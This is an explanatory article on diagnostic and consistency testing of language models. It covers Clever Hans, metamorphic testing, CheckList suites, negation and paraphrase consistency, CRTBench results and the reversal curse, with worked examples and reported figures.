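# Testing language models with controlled inputs: what diagnostic and consistency tests show about competence

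## What is a controlled-input test, and how is a suite of them built?

A controlled-input test changes one thing in a question and checks whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should. The method is older than computing, and one of its best-known early uses was on a horse. Researchers now use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a run of correct answers comes from the ability the questions are about or from something else that happens to go along with it. A test suite is a collection of these tests, organised by the abilities they target.

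### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans could answer correctly even when other people asked the questions.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying the test conditions one at a time, beginning with what the questioner knew. When he showed the horse Hans number cards that nobody present could see, 8% of 49 answers were right; when the questioner knew the number, 98% of 42 were. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst immediately repeated each trial with questioners who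 knew the total, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Next came the horse's view. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where it could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 where it certainly could not. (An earlier round with small blinders had been a mess. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had peeked, and 72% of those answers were right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, and on that count Hans would have scored about 53% without seeing anyone, which looks like a real ability. A control is only worth something if it actually holds.)

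Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten. The questioner bent forward very slightly after asking, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, which made Hans stop. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

The horse had a remarkable ability to read the questioner's head movement, not to do arithmetic. Years of public demonstrations could not show which ability it was using, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. Machine-learning researchers now call a cue like the head movement a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the usual test data but is not what the task is about.

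### Why a high score can mislead

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inside the model each token i gets a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

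T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. If "yes" has score 2, "no" has score 1 and there are no other options, the software picks "yes" about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero it always takes the likeliest token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). In practice the scores also vary. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes most of this variation to changes in server load. A single answer is therefore only one of several that the model could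 have given to the same question.

Developers usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of its individual answers that match the gold answers (those the test's makers count as correct). They measure it on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. This guards against plain memorisation of the training examples but does little against shortcuts, because the held-out examples normally come from the same collection and have the same quirks. For example, if reviewers who mention "Spielberg" mostly liked the film, that will be true in both the training data and the held-out data.

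*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips all affect performance. For example, most English speakers stumble over "the letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost has turned up", though it breaks no rule of English grammar. Linguists can't observe competence directly, so they have to infer it from performance, which is imperfect evidence. For a language model, competence means the underlying ability that a test is meant to reveal, and researchers disagree about how far it differs from performance.

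Performance can be measured in more than one way. Suppose three imaginary models each answer two questions ten times. The base question is "Is Lima south of Quito?" (it is), and the variant swaps the two cities. Consistency here is the share of the ten rounds in which a model answers "yes" to exactly one of the questions, since exactly one of the cities must be south of the other.

| Model | "Is Lima south of Quito?" | "Is Quito south of Lima?" | Accuracy | Consistency | Reliable? |
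|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "no" every time | "yes" every time | 0% | 100% | no |
| B | "yes" every time | "yes" every time | 50% | 0% | no |
| C | "yes" 9 times, "no" once | "no" 9 times, "yes" once | 90% | 80%, if the slips fall in different rounds | no |

Model A's answers are perfectly consistent with one another, but it has the geography reversed. Model B gets half the answers right, perhaps only by agreeing with whatever the question suggests. Model C usually gives the correct answer. None of the three is reliable, because a reliable model gives the correct answer every time, across repeated runs and close variants of the question.

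### If P, then Q

The Lima test works without an atlas. Anyone can see that B has gone wrong somewhere, even without knowing where Quito is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write down the general form:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are inputs and the y's are their correct answers. If the inputs stand in relation P, the correct answers must stand in relation Q. In the example, P is "the second question swaps the two cities" and Q is "exactly one answer is yes" (assuming the cities are at different latitudes). The tester replaces the y's with the model's answers. If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, though the test does not show which. Answers that satisfy Q can still be wrong, as both of model A's are.

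Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a case of metamorphic testing, which comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) complain that testers often lack an "oracle", a practical way to tell whether an output is right, and that they usually discard test cases that the program passes as uninformative.

One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. Their version has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half. When asked for 25, it skips past 18, happens to land on 25, and correctly returns position 6. That answer can be used to create two new tests. If 25 is at position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither.

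A program that finds the shortest route through a network is an example of a program with no oracle, because it is hard to check that a route really is the shortest when the network is large. But if every link can be travelled in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a program that reports two different distances has a fault.

This approach saves labour because somebody has to think of the relation only once. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) gives the simple example that a number and its negative have the same square, and points out that one such relation can be used to check millions of automatically generated inputs without anyone labelling them.

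This is harder for language than for arithmetic, because whether P holds is often debatable. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer" or "swapping the two people in a one-way relationship should flip the answer". They programmed 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of tests failed. They read 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 60% were real faults in the model. In the rest, the automatic change had typically shifted the meaning, or both answers were acceptable but worded differently. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. If the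 hand-checked failures are typical of all of them, which is far from certain, the true failure rate would be nearer 11% than 18%. Failures on automatically altered text are therefore best treated as possible faults until someone has checked them.

Cho and colleagues also graded the models in the usual way, against human labels. This caught more failures overall than metamorphic testing did, but it missed 11% of the failures that metamorphic testing found.

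### CheckList

Metamorphic relations are a technique for making individual tests, not for choosing which tests to make. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for making that choice, called CheckList, which remains a useful template for building a suite.

The tester draws a grid. Each row is an ability, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with:

- vocabulary
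- synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos and irrelevant additions
- names of people and places
- fairness
- order of events in time
- negation
- what pronouns refer to
- who did what to whom
- simple logic

Each column is a type of test, and the tester tries to fill every cell where a test makes sense.

A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy examples with known correct answers, all testing one behaviour. For example, a test of negation can check that a sentiment model does not classify "The food is not poor" as negative. The sentences are plain so that they contain few incidental clues to the answer.

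An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the model's prediction. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in an airline passenger's tweet should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for instance, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests compare predictions before and after the change, so they work on unlabelled text. But a program that labels every tweet "negative" would pass both examples, a failure that minimum functionality tests can catch.

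To produce cases in bulk, the tester writes a template with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of fillers for each slot, and the software generates every combination. The software can also use a language model to suggest fillers. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative. The result of each test is a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model does not behave as expected. When the model gave a probability as well as a label, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance case as a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

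A shorter version of the paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), prints part of the grid for Google's commercial sentiment service:

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

One overall accuracy figure would have averaged these results together. I think the names row is the best argument for having columns, because there were no failures on simple sentences containing names, but one prediction in five changed when the location did.

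In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the full procedure on commercial sentiment-analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had further trained on film reviews. The figures below are failure rates in per cent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (should not be negative) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
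| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (should not be negative) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." (negative) | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." (positive) | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
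| Change a location (same answer) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase (must not become more positive) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These systems are long out of date, but their results are still useful as history and as an example of how to read such tables. BERT and RoBERTa did very badly in the fourth row, mostly because their training data had only positive and negative labels, with no neutral one. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. Negation doesn't explain most of the failures, since both models did almost as badly on neutral sentences without it.

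The failures in the second and third rows are harder to dismiss. BERT and RoBERTa were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, yet BERT failed most of the simple sentences in those rows. BERT probably did better on the reviews because a real review containing "not" usually has many other words that show the reviewer's opinion.

The same thing happened on the task of deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where the two models had beaten the human score. RoBERTa failed every case of two tests. In one, it treated "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions, and in the other, it treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

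On a third task, answering questions about a short passage, a larger version of BERT was given texts of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time. When the job was secretary, it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. The grammar is identical throughout, so the difference must come from the names and the job.

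Ribeiro and colleagues checked in two ways whether the procedure helps people find faults. In one, they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service, who already tested their model heavily. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs they had not known about. There was no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated attention may explain some of the result.

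The second study did have a control group. Eighteen people with some background in language technology each had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task, writing only minimum functionality tests. A third worked unaided, a third got the list of abilities, and a third got the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
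| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that exposed a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of cases by forty, but the number of bugs rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. That difference is small compared with the variation between people, and with six people in a group it could easily be noise. The participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but a newcomer who rated the same bugs afterwards reached nearly identical totals.

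### A small suite for negation in film reviews

Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model handles negation when it labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They give the model exactly the same instructions each time and change only the review. The results below are invented to show the arithmetic.

The minimum functionality test uses the template "The {part} was {negator} {adjective}." There are four parts (plot, acting, ending, dialogue), three negators (not, never, by no means) and five positive adjectives (good, convincing, enjoyable, impressive, memorable). That makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 sentences, all with the gold answer "negative".

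This batch is not enough on its own, because a crude program that answers "negative" whenever a sentence contains a negator would get all 60 right. So the tester adds 60 more sentences with five negative adjectives (dull, clumsy, boring, awful, weak), where "The acting was not dull" should come out positive or neutral. The crude program gets all of these wrong, which brings its score down to 50%. A program that reads only the adjectives and ignores negators fails all 120. The tester also runs the 40 sentences with no negator ("The acting was dull"), because a model that gets those wrong has a problem with vocabulary, and its failures on the negated sentences would prove little about negation.

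| Type | What the tester does | Expected | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The ending was by no means good." and 119 others | The gold answer | 30 of 120 | 25% |
| Invariance | Changes "was not" to "wasn't" in 200 real reviews | Same label | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Directional expectation | Adds "I would not recommend it." to 200 real reviews | Probability of "positive" does not rise by more than 0.1 | 22 of 200 | 11% |

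The overall 25% failure rate can be misleading. If all 30 failures involve "by no means", the model fails 30 of the 40 sentences with that phrase (75%) and none of the 80 with "not" or "never", so "fails a quarter of negations" would describe it poorly. The rate also depends on which negators the tester includes. Adding two that the model handles correctly would lower it to 15% (30 of 200), and leaving out "by no means" would lower it to zero, even though the model's weakness would be the same. The rate therefore applies only to sentences built from the template and doesn't estimate how often the model will go wrong on the reviews people write.

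Cho and colleagues found many false alarms, so someone then has to read the 8 and the 22 failures and ask the model the same questions again to see which failures recur.

### What a suite leaves untested

A suite will miss any fault that nobody thought to test for, except by luck. The small suite above contains no sarcasm, no sentences like "I wish it had been good", and no review where the negation is three sentences away from what it negates. Microsoft's team came up with the "I wish it was good" kind during their session, but Ribeiro and colleagues had not. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in ordinary software, where they designed each new test around a particular fault they suspected.

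Passing a test is weak evidence that a model behaves correctly in general. The three commercial services all correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Fluri and colleagues point out that one counterexample proves a model is inconsistent, while for most properties it is very hard to prove that a model is consistent on all inputs. Passing is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the model on the suite.

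This kind of suite cannot address some problems, however many rows it has. Ribeiro and colleagues list mislabelled training data, the labellers' habits, worst-case attacks on a model's security, and the lack of insight into how the model produces its output.

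## Do models answer logically equivalent questions alike?

Models usually answer logically equivalent questions alike, but this depends heavily on what the rewording changes. Models from 2025 and 2026 rarely answer differently when a question is simply paraphrased. They do worse when the new wording adds negations or asks for a remembered fact in the reverse of the order they learned it.

### Birds cannot fly

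In one early test, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) negated thousands of fill-in-the-blank statements and compared the words that BERT and other models of the time ranked first before and after negation. The larger version of BERT ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In the largest group, about 20,000 facts, its first choice stayed the same after negation 45% of the time, compared with 89% for ELMo, an older model.

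A changed answer did not prove much either. BERT's first choice for "Lexus is not owned by ___" was Ferrari, which makes a true sentence. But for dates of birth, nearly all of BERT's first choices changed, and the predictions were often nonsense. The format is also a problem because the models had to fill the blank with something and had learned to predict the words people write, and people seldom write down what, for example, birds can't do.

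Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT from scratch on an invented world with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences. It memorised the training sentences, getting about 90% right, but got only about 20% right on sentences it had not seen. After further training on labelling sentences as true or false, it got all the unseen ones right. So the network could learn negation, but had not learned it from filling in blanks.

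Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested paraphrases in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Patterns for the same relation, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", should get the same answer. The larger BERT model answered correctly for 48.1% of facts in a standard wording. It gave matching answers to 61.1% of the pairs of wordings, and it was right in every wording for only 29.5% of facts. Elazar and colleagues also scored a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate, so they reported consistency and accuracy separately.

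Researchers still use the fill-in-the-blank format on base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, built a set of such tests called PROBCT. In the negation test, p is the probability that "dog" is an acceptable ending for "A Golden Retriever is a ___", and q is the same for "A Golden Retriever is not a ___". (They get p and q by scaling up the raw token probabilities to allow for the number of other plausible endings.) Exactly one of the two should be acceptable, and the probability of that is

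p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A pair passes if this is above ½, the value that coin-flipping would give. That happens only when one of p and q is above ½ and the other is below. Twelve models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters passed 16% to 23% of the pairs.

Another PROBCT test checks implication, such as whether a model that accepts "dog" also accepts "mammal". The larger models did worse. Google's Gemma 3 passed 80% of the time at its smallest size and 45% at its largest. A model fails only when it favours "dog" and doubts "mammal", so one that is unsure about everything passes easily. People also write "a golden retriever is a dog" far more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", and a larger model probably picks up this difference better. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners.

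### CRTBench

Asking a chat model whole questions avoids much of this trouble. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) does this with CRTBench, a suite of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four variants, for 1,750 questions in total. Fifty families test each of seven kinds of reasoning: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers ("all", "some"), chains of several inferences, nested negation, and conditional fallacies. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

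In one family of questions, the model gets the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, along with the fact that it is raining, and must answer "Is the ground wet?" The correct answer is yes. The first four rows below show variants of this question. Gu and Chen print no examples of the other two transformations, so the lamp examples show only the textbook pattern.

| Transformation | Example | Right answer | Families |
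|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes | 290 |
| Double negation | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes | 350 |
| Negation flip | "Is the ground not wet?" | No | 350 |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes | 300 |
| De Morgan | "The two lamps are not both on" becomes "At least one of the two lamps is off" | Same as base | 50 |
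| Quantifier rewrite | "Every lamp is on" becomes "No lamp is off" | Same as base | 60 |

Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. They report base accuracy, the share of base questions answered correctly, and family consistency, the share of families in which all five answers match the gold answers. The columns for single transformations give the share of families in which the model got both the base question and that variant right. "High" means high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model write more reasoning before it answers. All figures are percentages.

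| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contra-positive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive | De Morgan | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 100 | 78.3 |
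| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 100 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini score almost the same on the base questions but differ by 37 points on families, so a test with only base questions would have missed the difference. OpenAI built o4-mini for reasoning. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised its score only from 60.3% to 61.7%, whereas increasing its reasoning effort raised it to 85.4%.

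### What a family score counts

The family score measures correctness as well as consistency, so a model that got all five versions wrong in a matching way would be perfectly consistent and still score zero. This rarely happens here, because the base answers are nearly always right. When the base answer is right and a variant's answer is wrong, the two answers are inconsistent, provided the variant is equivalent to the base question, but the score does not show what caused the inconsistency.

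Ordinary error can produce a low score. Suppose a model gets any question right 90% of the time, whatever the wording, and its slips are independent. It will get all five versions right with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of the time. That is about what GPT-5.4-mini scored, from a model with no particular weakness for rewording.

GPT-5.4-mini's failures, by contrast, seem scattered, with different variants going wrong in different families. It gets 98.9% of the base questions right, but its family score is 60.3%. If it were as accurate on every variant and its errors were independent, its family score would be about 95%, so some variants must be harder for it than the base questions. Multiplying its accuracy rates for contrapositives, double negations, negation flips and passives gives 57%, close to its actual score. The family score therefore seems to add little to the separate columns.

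A variant can be harder just because its wording is hard to read. "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" would confuse many people. Even "Is the ground not wet?" is awkward, since English speakers may answer "No, it's wet" or "Yes, it's wet" and mean the same thing. Gu and Chen write that people also struggle with negation, but substantially less than language models do. However, they didn't test people on these questions.

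Some variants also don't match their labels. In one family, the base question is whether cats are mammals, and the "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The base question has no if-then rule to contrapose, so the variant is only a roundabout way of asking it. Another variant, "Being a dog is sufficient for being a mammal", is labeled a passive but has no passive verb.

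A third rewording changes the logic of the question. The base question says that dogs are mammals and that this animal is a mammal, then asks whether it is necessarily a dog (no). The "negation flip" asks "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?", and the gold answer is again no. Answering "no" and then "yes" would be wrong but not inconsistent, because together those answers mean that the animal is not a dog. Gu and Chen checked the families by hand, but they did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed. The column for each transformation is therefore best read as a rate for a loose group of rewordings.

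### The 119 answers of "cannot be determined"

With and without high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% on families, but it failed different families in each setting. With high effort, its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without extra reasoning, and to 119 with high effort. Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong and call the failure "overcautious hedging". At high effort, the other 131 answers were all correct, so the model never gave a wrong "yes" or "no".

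The wording could justify some of those answers. Here is an invented example: "All the unicorns in the park are white. Is at least one unicorn in the park white?" In everyday speech, and in Aristotle's logic, "all the unicorns" implies that there are some, so the answer is yes. In modern logic, the first sentence is true even if the park has no unicorns, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A model that reasons at length is more likely to notice this. Gu and Chen say that the model often treated "valid universal/existential inferences" as undetermined, which is where the two kinds of logic disagree. Since they print none of the quantifier questions, we can't tell from the paper how many of the 119 answers were defensible.

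The wording of the questions can't excuse all of the inconsistent answers. GPT-5.4 answered "undetermined" to 38 of the 50 double negations but to only 24 of the 50 base questions. So in at least 14 families, it answered the base question with a yes or no but called the double negation undetermined. If the two questions in each pair are equivalent, those answers are inconsistent whichever logic one prefers.

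### The reversal curse

The rain question contains everything needed to answer it. Another weakness appears when the model has to supply the fact from memory.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model a little further on these facts. For 30 of the facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 phrasings. They then asked the model about the first two groups, using phrasings it had not seen.

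| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.)

In the reverse direction, when the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the list. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better, and neither did a small version trained on more than ten times as much data.

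Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. This produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, GPT-4 answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to disclose information about private individuals. However, Llama 1 models without such training showed the same gap.

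The failure almost vanishes when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of nearly every size were right 100% of the time when the prompt stated the fact in one order and asked for it in the other. A model can use every word of the prompt as it answers, so it only has to find the name next to the description, and their order hardly matters. For a fact seen only in training, the model has to rely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make each next word more likely given the words before it. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. Berglund and colleagues offered this explanation only as a sketch.

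### What causes it

Later experiments mostly support the sketch. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text. GLM got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested separately whether a model understands that "son of" is the inverse of "father of" and whether it can recall two names in the opposite order. The original experiment had tested both at once. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading only that A is the father of B, a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time under good training conditions. That question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. When the order was reversed as well, accuracy dropped substantially.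 Training on both orders reduced the problem, so the models had learned what "son of" means but had trouble recalling the names in reverse.

In a similar experiment in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training sentence and had the model restore them. One version of this method reached 86.4% on reversed facts about invented celebrities, and another reached 45.0%. Both fell to 0% when the name that the reversed question would later ask for was never hidden, so the model has to practise producing that name during training.

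Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the internal states of the models that had passed. If a model stored one fact that it could read in both directions, its states for the two directions should be close together or related in a regular way. They found neither, and concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries. Their method could detect only simple (linear) relations, so a more complicated one remains possible. Even so, answering both questions correctly does not show that a model uses a single stored fact for both.

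Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tested a simpler remedy. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. Although these sentences don't include any information about who is married to whom, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost 0% to 50%. For a simplified one-layer model, Ma and colleagues proved that training on forward facts alone gives the right name the same score as every other candidate name, which matches what Berglund and colleagues had measured in GPT-3. Adding the identity sentences gives the right name a higher score than all the others. This also fits the finding about practice, since "The name of Alice is Alice" gives the model practice at producing "Alice".

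*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a more basic cause: these networks are bad at joining information about one concept when it is spread across the network. This explanation could be compatible with the one based on word order, since a network that joined everything about Alice might not need training in both directions.

More data helps only to a limited extent. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most facts are rare even in trillions of words of text, so they may never appear in the reverse order. The researchers propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact.

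A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence, since "A beagle is a dog" does not imply "A dog is a beagle". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two ends of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test built from such swaps may give models higher scores for reversing too much.

### Reversal in newer models

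By 2026 the gap was much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, the study first checked whether the model could complete the original passage, as evidence that it had stored the fact. It then asked for the fact in both the forward direction (the order in the article) and the reverse. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the forward direction and 74% in reverse when it answered immediately. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

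Reversed questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it. However, a model could also pick the right option using only the forward link. If the question is who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from "Oasis" and check whether the Boardwalk follows. A model that reasons before answering could do the same by writing down a few candidates and checking each one. So these results show that newer models can often get around the problem, but not that they store facts in a form that works in both directions.

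### Paraphrases and stray sentences

Calderon and colleagues also asked every question in two phrasings, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural. They found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. This is good evidence that neither phrasing was harder overall, but a model could still have answered some questions correctly only in the first phrasing and as many others only in the second.

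In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used two language models to paraphrase multiple-choice questions, giving three wordings of each, and tested Llama-3.1-8B on every wording with the options in eight different orders. He kept the 10,274 of 31,610 questions (about a third) that the model answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two wordings, but not all three. He then tested other models on these questions. Choi reports a logarithmic score, which can be converted to the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings. On general knowledge questions, this was about 22 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

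These figures are a poor guide to everyday questions because Choi chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B had already had trouble with, which also makes that model look worse compared with the others. On mathematics, Mistral-7B had a smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B (15 points against 26), but it answered only 34% of questions correctly, against 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. After Choi trained Llama-3.1-8B to restate each question before answering, its spread on general knowledge fell from 22 points to 16, but its accuracy on mathematics dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%.

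Another approach is to ask the same question with and without an irrelevant sentence in front of it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026), one question is which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and the added sentence is "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." For each question, Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the two sets differed. Their score, called cross-contextual consistency, is 1 when the extra sentences make no difference and falls towards 0 as the two sets diverge.

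Stable answers were correct more often. When one correct and one incorrect answer to school arithmetic problems were picked at random, the correct one had the higher consistency score about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models, compared with 50% for guessing. For short factual questions, the figure was 82%. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking for agreement gave 86% and 79%, so most of the signal does not depend on the extra sentences.

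On high-school statistics the figure was only 60%. On many of those questions, the models' wrong answers stayed the same whatever sentence came first, which Wu and colleagues attribute to misconceptions the models share.

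## Can answers be checked when nobody knows the right ones?

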